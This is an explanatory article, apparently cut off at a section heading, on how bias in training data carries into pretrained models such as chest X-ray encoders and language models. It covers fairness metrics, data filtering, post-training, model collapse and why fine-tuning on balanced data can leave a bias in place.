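# How bias in training data carries into pretrained models, and what transparency statements can and cannot do about it

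## What do "bias", "pretrained model" and "transparency statement" mean here?

A pretrained model, also called a foundation model, is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a very large body of data and other people reuse as the starting point for many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples; others work on photographs, video or medical scans. Reuse lets a hospital or a small company build on such a model with a fraction of the data it would otherwise need. It also lets a skew in the original data, such as a shortage of images from one group of patients, reach products whose makers never saw that data. Researchers call this problem bias, but the word has several meanings, and a model can be biased in one sense and not in another. Many developers also publish a transparency statement, which gives some account of their data and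 its known limits, partly to discourage people from using a model where it is unsuitable.

### From a hospital archive to a patient

Google's *CXR Foundation* is a pretrained model for chest X-rays. Its current version, the second, dates from August 2024. Google trained it on X-rays from a public archive in Boston (243,324 images), a medical centre in Illinois (165,182) and five hospitals in India (485,082). Google puts the total at 821,544, although these figures add up to 893,588. Google labelled each image normal or abnormal using the radiologists' reports. Training then adjusted the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until X-rays produced similar outputs if they shared a label and dissimilar outputs if they didn't.

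The finished model turns an X-ray into a representation, a list of numbers (here 32 rows of 768) that summarises the image. It does not make a diagnosis. The part of a model that produces the representation is called the encoder.

Another team then uses the encoder on terms the developer sets. An academic-use licence, for instance, allows research but forbids clinical or commercial use. The team may need very few images to adapt the encoder to its downstream task, meaning a specific use such as detecting tuberculosis. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that with an earlier version of Google's model, 45 X-rays were enough to train a tuberculosis detector that did no worse than radiologists. A team can look through 45 images in an afternoon, but it has no say over the 800,000 or so used to pretrain the encoder.

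The chain ends with a decision about a person. Hospital software marks an X-ray as suspicious or leaves it unmarked, which affects how soon the patient is treated. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a tool of this kind from the company DeepHealth, which uses a foundation model to locate suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The chain is similar for text. A developer gathers web pages and trains a model to predict missing words, a recruitment firm adapts the model to sort online biographies by occupation, and the results affect whether an applicant gets a call.

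Sometimes a pretrained model is itself built from another pretrained model. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes MedSigLIP, an encoder for medical images. Google took a general-purpose image encoder and trained it further on a mix of the earlier general data and more than 33 million pairs of medical images and texts, giving the medical data a weight of only 2%. Both datasets therefore influence any skin-lesion app built on MedSigLIP.

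### How teams adapt a model

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on data for a new task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to identify people's occupations from their online biographies. They attached a small output layer and made three passes through the training set. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and can change all of them, including the encoder's, but a short round may leave much of the pretrained structure intact.

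With frozen features, the team leaves the developer's encoder unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its representations. Glocker and colleagues had to work this way because Google kept the weights of the early version of its X-ray model private and offered only an interface that accepted an image and returned its representation. They trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on these representations. This approach takes little compute because any number of classifiers can reuse the output of one pass through the encoder. But if the encoder has discarded some detail of the image, no classifier trained on its output can recover it.

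Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model responds to them. With a model that handles both images and text, a prompt can stand in for a classifier. For example, Google's X-ray model can compare an image's representation with those of the phrases "pleural effusion present" (fluid around the lungs) and "normal X-ray", and score the image by which is nearer. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias after Prompting* that prompting is the only option for many users, because they lack the computing power, the task data, the expertise or access to the weights. Most of the language models that people prompt have already been through post-training, in which a developer turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant.

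### Counting errors by group

Suppose a hospital tests an X-ray tool on 200 men and 200 women who all have a collapsed lung. The tool flags 180 of the men and 150 of the women. Its true positive rate, the share of ill people it flags, is 90% for men and 75% for women. Its false negative rate, the share of ill people it misses, is 10% for men and 25% for women. The two rates always add up to 100% for each group, so the gap between men and women, called a subgroup disparity, is 15 percentage points by either measure.

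$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{ill people flagged}}{\text{all ill people}} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{ill people missed}}{\text{all ill people}}$$

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, call the missed cases underdiagnosis, because the system declares an ill person healthy and treatment may come late. When the system's job is to predict "no finding", a missed case is a false positive, not a false negative, because the ill patient wrongly gets that label. Real gaps can be much larger than the one above. In 2026, *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* reported underdiagnosis rates for three frozen encoders, including MedSigLIP, on a benchmark of chest scans for blood clots in the lung. The rates were 63% to 80% for patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% for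 those aged 75 to 90.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of bias. A system that is right for 95% of a group of 900 people and 60% of a group of 100 is right for 91.5% of the 1,000 people overall.

A true positive rate also means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy people the tool flags by mistake. A tool that flags everybody has a true positive rate of 100% in every group. Glocker and colleagues set each model's decision threshold so that the false positive rate was 20% over all patients before comparing the groups. Small groups need extra care because, with 20 ill patients, one more missed case lowers the true positive rate by five percentage points.

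Comparing error rates is one of several ways to define fairness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, under which a model is fair to two groups if its outputs get the same average on a chosen score for both. Some definitions conflict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the best-known conflict, which is between "equalized odds" and calibration. Equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates across groups, while calibration requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct in each group. When a disease is more common in one group, a system cannot satisfy both except in very restrictive cases.

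For example, suppose a tool has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If 500 of 1,000 people in one group are ill, the tool flags 450 people, of whom 89% are ill. If 100 of 1,000 people in the other group are ill, it flags 170, of whom only 47% are ill. A flagged person is therefore much more likely to be ill in the first group, even though the tool's error rates are the same in both.

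### Four things people call bias

A stereotyped association is a statistical link between a social group and some trait or role. Concern about such links in reusable models dates back to word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that embeddings from news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", as described in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020). In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues developed a test for such associations that measures how close words for men and women are to words for family and work.

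A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but is not reliably connected to what the system should detect. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain that doctors have already inserted, a model can score well by detecting drains. It will then fail on the untreated patients who most need it. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that medical devices visible in the images might contribute to the disparities they measured, but they do not establish this.

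Underrepresentation means that the data contain too few people from a group, given who the system will be used on. In CheXpert, a widely used X-ray collection from Stanford, 11,999 of the 223,458 images (about 5%) come from Black patients. The share is about 16% in the version of the Boston archive that Yang, Liu and colleagues used, which includes no patients under 18. The lack of children does not matter for a tool used only on adults, but it makes the data unsuitable for a tool in a children's hospital.

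The remaining sense of bias, a disparity in errors between subgroups, describes what happens to people, while the other senses describe data or the inside of a model.

A system can have any one of the four without the others. The table gives invented figures for four classifiers that pick out surgeons from online biographies. The spurious cue is the page layout of a website that many of the surgeons' biographies came from.

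| Classifier | Link between "surgeon" and "he" in the encoder (0 = none) | Accuracy lost without the page layout | Women among surgeons in the training data | Male surgeons recognised | Female surgeons recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 points | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 0 | 20 points | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 0 | 0 points | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| D | 0 | 0 points | 50% | 80% | 65% |

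Classifier A has a stereotyped encoder, but its final layer relies on words such as "operated", not on the stereotype. Glocker and colleagues make a similar point about X-rays. Bias in the features need not be a problem, so one has to check whether it affects the diagnosis. Classifier B relies on a page layout that male and female surgeons share, so it will fail on other websites, equally for both sexes. Classifier C saw few women in training, but surgeons of both sexes describe their work alike, so what it learned from the men also applies to the women. Classifier D has balanced data and an encoder free of stereotypes but still misclassifies more women, perhaps because their biographies are shorter and contain less information. In practice, these four kinds of bias often occur together, and one can cause another.

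### Upstream and downstream bias

Upstream bias is bias that researchers measure in the pretrained model itself, before anyone adapts it. Downstream bias is what they measure in the adapted system as it does its task. (Many papers say intrinsic and extrinsic.) Steed and colleagues measured both for occupations. Upstream, they gave RoBERTa sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon" and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to them:

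$$\text{upstream bias} = \log\frac{p_{\text{she}}}{\pi_{\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{\pi_{\text{he}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the full sentence and *π* is the probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by *π* removes any general tendency to favour one pronoun, leaving only the pronoun's link with the occupation. Zero means there is no link, and a negative value means the occupation is linked more with "he".

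To measure bias downstream, they fine-tuned the model to classify biographies and divided the true positive rate for people with she/her pronouns by the rate for people with he/him pronouns. They had first deleted the pronouns from the texts, so any difference had to come through other words, such as "mother". Surgeons with he/him pronouns were still about 1.3 times as likely as surgeons with she/her pronouns to have their biographies classified correctly.

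Bias transfer means that upstream bias persists in the adapted system. Steed and colleagues argue that the extent of this transfer determines where a remedy should go. Suppose an X-ray tool misses more disease in women. If the problem starts in the encoder, its developer should fix it, since a single repair would help every team that builds on the model, and a team using frozen features could do little about it alone. If the problem starts in the task data, for example because radiologists mislabelled more of the women's images, repairing the encoder would take a lot of work and change little, and the adapting team has to correct its own labels. An upstream test alone cannot show which case applies. It would flag classifier A, which treats men and women alike, and pass classifier D.

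The two measurements are hard to compare because a log-probability and a ratio of error rates are different kinds of quantity, and a weak correlation between them may only reflect that difference. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore measured both upstream and downstream bias by how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one. They caution that even with this shared measure, a correlation between upstream and downstream bias does not prove that one causes the other.

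### Transparency statements

A transparency statement is any published account of a model's data sources and known limits. It may be a datasheet, a model card or a summary that the law requires. A datasheet describes how and why someone made a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card covers a model's training, evaluation, intended uses and limits in a short fixed format. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a document listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions for dataset makers include whether the data identify subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and how large each one is. All such documents rest on the claim that people who know where the data came from can choose suitable data and avoid unsuitable uses. For example, Google warns in the statement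 for its X-ray model that the training images came only from the United States and India and that the model may not work well for other countries, patient populations or makes of scanner. A hospital in Brazil could therefore decide to test the model on its own patients first. A datasheet's value depends on how open the dataset's makers choose to be, and Gebru and colleagues do not offer it as proof of what a dataset contains.

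## How does a skew in the training data enter a pretrained model?

A language model begins pretraining with random weights and no knowledge of grammar or the world. At each step, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. After trillions of words, the model writes fluently. It also links social groups with traits, because the text contains such links and learning them helps it predict the next word.

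### Why prediction rewards a stereotype

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and that the next word is "she" in 80% of them and "he" in the other 20%. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a confident mistake costs a lot. If the model gives "she" the probability *q* and "he" the rest, its average penalty in bits is

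$$L(q) = -0.8\,\log_2 q \;-\; 0.2\,\log_2(1-q)$$

A model that gives the pronouns equal probability (*q* = 0.5) has an average penalty of 1 bit. The penalty is lowest, at 0.72 bits, when *q* matches the corpus frequency of 0.8, and it rises to 0.92 bits at *q* = 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model away from both an even split and the assumption that every nurse is a woman.

The model learns grammar from the same penalty. "The nurses" comes before "were" far more often than before "was", so a model that gives "were" a higher probability has a lower penalty. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the pattern in the text comes from a rule of English, a fact about who works in hospitals or a prejudice common among people who write online.

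Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 short windows of text. "She" appears in a fifth of them, and "nurse" appears in 1,000. If the two words were unrelated, about 200 of the "nurse" windows would also contain "she", but 600 do, three times as many.

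| Word | Windows containing it | Expected with "nurse" if unrelated | Actual number with "nurse" | PMI with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 200,000 | 200 | 600 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| he | 300,000 | 300 | 150 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit |

Given no other clue, a model that fits these counts assigns "she" an 80% probability (600 of 750) when choosing between "he" and "she" for a nurse, even though "he" is more common in the corpus as a whole. The word "nurse" raises the odds of "she" against "he" from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of six, and the logarithm of that factor is the gap between the two PMI values (2.58 bits). For this simple model, the upstream bias formula that Steed and colleagues used gives the same result, since it also compares each pronoun's probability with and without the occupation.

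Real models use far more context than a single word, so if a passage has already mentioned the nurse's beard, a good model will write "he". The association has the most influence when the rest of the text doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, which is often the case in a short prompt. The way people use the model can also strengthen the association. An application that always picks the most likely word will write "she" for every such nurse, rather than for 80% of them.

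### How early the association forms

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this process in real models. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved throughout training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open language models.

The bias tests mainly used pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks" from the CrowS-Pairs benchmark. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, and a second benchmark, StereoSet, supplied another 2,106.

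The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion weights, was pretrained for 1.9 million steps. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% to 58% in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of the total. The score gained less than two points over the rest of pretraining, and post-training did not change it.

| CrowS-Pairs category | Untrained | After 7% of pretraining | End of pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
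| All pairs | 46% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Gender | 57% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| Race or colour | 53% | 58% | 59% | 56% |
| Nationality | 38% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| Socioeconomic status | 47% | 63% | 71% | 71% |
| Religion | 21% | 43% | 43% | 44% |

In the first column, the untrained model favours the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, although it has no associations with any religion. That figure must come from features of the sentences themselves, perhaps the length or spelling of particular words. Within a category, the rise from the starting value is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%, which is not a dependable neutral point.

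The model was learning English over the same period. When it was tested on guessing the last word of a passage, the typical probability it gave to the correct word rose from zero to 0.15 by step 130,000, then more slowly to 0.21. Over the first ten checkpoints, this probability and the bias score had a correlation of 0.96.

Two curves can rise together for different reasons, so Yahia and colleagues also examined the training text. In one pair of test sentences, the first says Italy is full of lazy people and the second says it is full of diligent people. The researchers counted how often "Italy" occurred within 40 words of each adjective in a sample of the corpus, calculated the PMI of "Italy" with each adjective, and subtracted one value from the other. They did the same for the other pairs in both benchmarks and compared the results with the models' preferences, adjusting for word frequency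 and sentence length. They found no correlation in untrained models, but from training step 2,000 onwards the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. They could follow OLMo 2 further, and its correlation lasted through post-training.

This correlation with word counts fits the account that models learn bias from co-occurrence, although the models could have picked up the stereotypes from subtler features of the same pages. The correlation also does not allow anyone to calculate a model's bias in advance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers now routinely forecast a model's overall prediction error before training it, while forecasts of bias are at a much earlier stage.

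Chance also has some influence on a model's biases. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model, trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The versions' overall CrowS-Pairs scores were all between 48.8% and 52.8%, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%. That category has only 72 pairs, so some of the spread is noise in the test, but a developer cannot assume that two training runs on the same corpus will produce the same biases. Picking the best run does not solve the problem, because the version closest to 50% on one benchmark was not the closest on the other.

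### Skew from choices made before training

The counts that a model fits depend on which pages exist, which ones a crawler collects and which ones the developer keeps, so they differ from the counts for the language as a whole. An active minority of users writes most of the web, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a disproportionate share of these users live in rich, Western countries and have more education than most people.

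Developers then filter the pages for quality. They often train a classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and keep the pages that score highest. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter for GPT-3's training data gave higher ratings to text from larger, wealthier and urban schools. Another method keeps text that a small language model finds easy to predict, which disfavours dialects that were rare in that model's own training data. The software that first sorts pages by language is also unreliable for minority dialects and less common languages, so more of those pages are discarded.

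Blocklists are cruder because they ignore context. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed any text that contained a word from a list of sexual terms. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran this list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

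Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates do not describe the web in general. Within that set, the difference between groups is large. Not every filter flags the same group more often. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones, because it contains no terms specific to transgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text may be lower. A toxicity filter flagged one sentence that describes how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

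Such removals can change a model's predictions without changing the associations it learns. In the nurse example, suppose a filter deletes half of all the windows that contain "she", regardless of subject. "Nurse" now occurs with "she" 300 times and with "he" 150 times, so the model's odds of "she" for a nurse fall from 4:1 to 2:1. Its prediction for nurses has become more even, but for most other people it now leans further towards "he". The association between "nurse" and "she" has not changed, because the odds across the corpus have also halved, from 2:3 to 1:3, and "nurse" still multiplies them by six. A filter can change that factor only if it removes some subjects more than others. A list of sexual terms could well do so, since it is more likely to delete a page on women's health than a page on women's tennis.

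Models that handle images pick up skew through captions. Developers collect pictures from the web with their alt text, the description a page provides for people who cannot see the image. Much of this text is useless or missing, so developers discard the pairs that match badly, often using CLIP, an earlier pretrained model from OpenAI. OpenAI trained CLIP to produce similar representations for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar ones for an image and a different image's caption. In theory, the best similarity score for this task is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption, plus a constant. CLIP's training therefore rewards it for reproducing the associations in its data, as next-word prediction does for a language model.

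In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the standard CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs of images and captions, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. They had commercial face-recognition software label 11,000 of the images that each showed a single face. Before filtering, there were 42% more male faces than female ones; afterwards there were 64% more. English captions made up about 36% of the original data, and 48% of them passed the filter, so they make up roughly 57% of the filtered data. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more of what was already scarce.

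The gender labels are estimates from software that uses only two gender categories and makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. A second labelling method gave a smaller gap in the same direction, with 28% of male faces and 25% of female faces passing. The filter was also more likely to pass captions containing "technology" or "career" if they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" if they mentioned women. The stereotypes in one pretrained model therefore affect which data is used to train the next.

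### Changing the data does not reliably lower the bias

Yahia and colleagues tested whether choosing better data sources reduces bias, using 25 models of one billion weights each. The models came from a project that varied the data recipe but kept the architecture and amount of training the same. All 25 scored above 50% on both benchmarks. The table gives the overall scores for some of them. Dolma, DCLM and Falcon+CC are large text collections drawn mostly from the web.

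| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| 75% Dolma, 25% DCLM | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% Dolma, 50% DCLM | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 25% Dolma, 75% DCLM | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| DCLM | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM, top 10% by quality | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| Falcon+CC | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality | 59.7% | 63.7% |

Reddit, a discussion site, is an obvious possible source of bias. Removing it from the training data moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. The overall scores hardly changed. The removal would look like a success judged on gender alone, while the conclusion about race would depend on which benchmark was used.

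Blends of Dolma and DCLM mostly scored between the two collections, but on StereoSet the blend with 75% DCLM scored higher than either collection alone. Keeping only the documents that a quality classifier ranked in the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM. The model trained on the 3% of DCLM that a classifier rated most educational had the lowest CrowS-Pairs score, 52.0%. On StereoSet it scored 60.0%, only about two points below unfiltered DCLM.

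Many of these differences are too small to interpret, because the 95% confidence interval around each score is about ±2 points. Yahia and colleagues also tested only one training run per recipe, and the ten Pythia models trained on identical data differed by up to 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs. The safest reading is that no recipe removed the bias and that each source's effect depends on what else is in the mix. If so, readers could not tell from a list of sources how biased a model is.

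### What post-training leaves in place

Although the scores stayed stable after post-training, the model could be producing similar results through new internal mechanisms. Yahia and colleagues checked for this with activation patching, which tests which internal states cause an output. They used base and post-trained versions of three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

The method has three runs. In the first, the model reads both sentences of a pair normally, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each word. In the second they add random noise to the word that names the group, which weakens the preference for the stereotyped sentence. In the third they keep the noise but restore the original activation at one word and one layer, and measure how much of the lost preference comes back:

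$$\text{effect of a state} = \frac{\text{preference after restoring it} - \text{preference with noise}}{\text{normal preference} - \text{preference with noise}}$$

A value of 1 means that restoring this one state recovers all of the lost preference, and 0 means it recovers none. For gender in the base OLMo 2 model, the normal preference was 0.241, measured as a difference in average log-probability, and noise reduced it by 0.096. Restoring the group word's activation in the first layer recovered 70% of that loss.

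The base and post-trained versions gave closely similar curves across the layers. The researchers also inserted activations from the base model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, the inserted activations worked as well as the model's own, with differences of at most 0.024 on the scale above. Post-training evidently preserved how these models represent the groups internally. This is less surprising given how little it changed the weights. In all three families, the median cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices before and after post-training was at least 0.987, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

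The strength of the preferences shifted a little. For stereotypes about professions, it grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5. It shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2, but that change is within the margin of error. For race, it fell by 2% to 4% in all three models, also within the margin of error.

The noise experiment also suggests that the benchmark counts some preferences that are not stereotypes. In the base OLMo 2 model, adding noise to the group word removed only 40% of the preference for the stereotyped sentence for gender, and just over half of it for race and professions. Some of the remaining preference may persist because the noise does not hide the word completely. But some of it probably reflects a general preference for one of the two contrasting words, whichever group the sentence is about.

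The study also covers only models far smaller than the strongest current systems. Its largest model has 13 billion weights, and the patching covered only models of 1 to 1.5 billion. Comparing the probabilities of two ready-made sentences also differs from asking an assistant a question. Post-training may teach a model to avoid stereotypes in its answers while leaving the underlying probabilities much the same. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering benchmark, but the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, which made their bias scores unreliable. The results therefore show that an association persists inside small models, but not whether it survives fine-tuning and affects a particular task.

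### When models train on text that models wrote

Language models generate a growing share of the text on the web, and developers also use them to produce training data. A skew in one model can therefore enter the training data of the next. Researchers already knew that repeated training on generated text can cause model collapse, in which rare words and facts disappear and quality declines. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) asked whether gaps between groups also grow, and how soon.

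They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written online biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They then had the model write a new set of biographies, trained it on that set, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. In the main version, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and wrote the rest. They tested it on unseen human-written biographies by having it choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between biographies of men and women. The gender gap in the table combines all 28 differences as a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

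| Round | Gender gap, generated text | General knowledge, generated text | Gender gap, human text only | General knowledge, human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (human biographies) | 13.2 points | 42.1% | 13.2 points | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 12.6 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 11.3 | 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 12.4 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | – | – |

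The last two columns show the control, in which the model kept training on the original human biographies. Its general knowledge declined at a similar pace, so the decline comes largely from repeated training on a narrow kind of text. The gender gap grew only when the model trained on generated text. In the fifth round of that training, its recognition rate was 43 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses, up from 9 at the start, and 49 points higher for male attorneys than for female attorneys, up from 21. Figures for single professions vary widely between rounds (the gap for physicians was 44 points in round 4 and 12 in round 5), so the combined figure is more reliable.

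Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened by 2.7 points while general knowledge scores stayed level. But the biggest jump came in round 4, when those scores had already fallen by a fifth. A variant of the experiment supports the conclusion more strongly. In it, each round's model started from the same earlier weights, and the generator was given three sample biographies instead of an opening. Over five rounds, the gap grew from 13.2 to 18.9 points, while accuracy at naming professions rose from 80% to 82% and general knowledge scores fell by only five points.

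The standard measures would have given a developer little warning. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the main version, but Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's own training text, and generated text is easier to predict. On CrowS-Pairs, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender fell from 57.8% at the start to 55.6% at the end, even though the gap on the actual task had grown by almost half.

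One possible cause is the way models generate text. Developers often sample words at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. At the 0.9 used here, odds of 4:1 for "she" become about 4.7:1 in the generated text. If the next model fits that text exactly and generates at the same setting, the odds rise again, and after five rounds they exceed 10:1. The experiment did not isolate this effect, and the gap can shrink if the model collapses. When training continued from the model's latest weights and the model generated text from sample biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in round 2 and then shrank to 13.5. By then its general-knowledge score was 25%, the level of random guessing, and a model that answers at random makes about as many mistakes on men as on women.

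These results come from one very small model and one kind of English text. Outside the laboratory, generated pages mix with human ones. Earlier studies found that enough human text can prevent or weaken ordinary model collapse, but it may not stop the gender gap from growing. In the main version of this experiment, the gap widened even though humans wrote the opening of every biography, nearly half of the text on average.

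## Why can a bias survive fine-tuning on balanced data?

Fine-tuning on balanced data, in which the unwanted feature doesn't help predict the label, sometimes removes a pretrained model's bias. The result depends largely on how the data was balanced. A team can include the feature equally often under each label, or it can leave out every example that has the feature. If the feature never appears, fine-tuning provides no signal to change how the model responds to it.

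### What a training step can change

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. A logistic function σ turns the total into a probability. After each example, training changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

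$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y\big)\,x$$

Here *x* is the list of features, *y* is the correct label (1 or 0) and *η* sets the step size. The part in brackets is a single number, the error, so the step is a multiple of *x*, and an example doesn't change the weight of any feature that is 0 in it. If a feature is 0 in every fine-tuning example, its weight keeps its pretrained value, however long fine-tuning lasts.

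The same holds for any combination of features that the new data leave at zero, and small datasets leave many combinations at zero. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A linear classifier that works on raw pixels and is fine-tuned on 1,000 such photographs can change in at most 1,000 of 150,528 independent directions.

In a simple model of the X-ray tool that detects chest drains when it should detect collapsed lungs, the first feature is +1 if the image shows the edge of a collapsed lung and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if there is a drain and 0 if there isn't. Pretraining has produced the weights 2 and 3. A hospital that knows about the problem fine-tunes the model only on images without drains, one in ten of which is mislabeled. The first weight rises from 2 to 2.2, where the predicted probability matches the 90% of labels that are correct (σ(2.2)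 ≈ 0.9). The second weight stays at 3 because the second feature is 0 in all of these images.

The tool works well on every image without a drain, including the hospital's test set. But if a patient's lung has re-expanded and the drain is still in, the score is −2.2 + 3 = 0.8, so the tool gives a 69% probability of a collapsed lung.

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) proved a general version of this result. If the step size is suitable and the training loss has a minimum, the final weights are the sum of a part determined only by the new data and the part of the starting weights that lies in directions where the new data have no component. In the example, the final weights (2.2, 3) are the sum of (2.2, 0), which comes from the new data, and (0, 3), which comes from the starting weights.

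Now suppose the hospital adds drains to the data in a balanced way, with ten images for each of the four combinations of lung and drain. One label in ten is again wrong. Each pass adds up the steps for all 40 images, with *η* at 0.1.

| Passes over the data | Weight on lung edge | Weight on drain | Predicted probability of collapse, healthy lung with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 69% |
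| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 41% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Very many | 2.2 | 0 | 10% |

The drain's weight shrinks toward zero, but 40% of it remains after five passes. So even data that vary the feature correctly can leave some bias behind if the fine-tuning is short. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would in time erode a weight that the data never touch, but the effect is tiny. At the settings Salman and colleagues used in one experiment, it would remove less than 0.1% of such a weight.

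Real networks have many layers, and a single neuron responds to several features at once, so training on one feature can alter the response to another. The linear case is therefore only a guide to how real networks behave. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) extends the argument to a two-layer linear model, in which the representation again changes only in directions that the training data span.

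With more than one layer, pretraining can also make a feature quicker to relearn. Suppose a feature's influence is the product of a hidden weight and an output weight that starts at zero. A training step changes the output weight in proportion to the hidden one, so at first a feature with a hidden weight of 3 gains influence nine times as fast as one with a hidden weight of 1. If the old shortcut is even slightly useful on the new data, the network picks it up early. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks of roughly this kind. It finds that the size of the random weights before pretraining affects how strongly fine-tuning depends on pretraining, and that under some settings the dependence disappears. The same settings affected how well ordinary image-recognition networks performed after fine-tuning. The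 theory concerns accuracy and doesn't deal with groups of people, but it suggests that a bias could persist more strongly in one model than in another with the same pretraining data.

### Features that the new data never show

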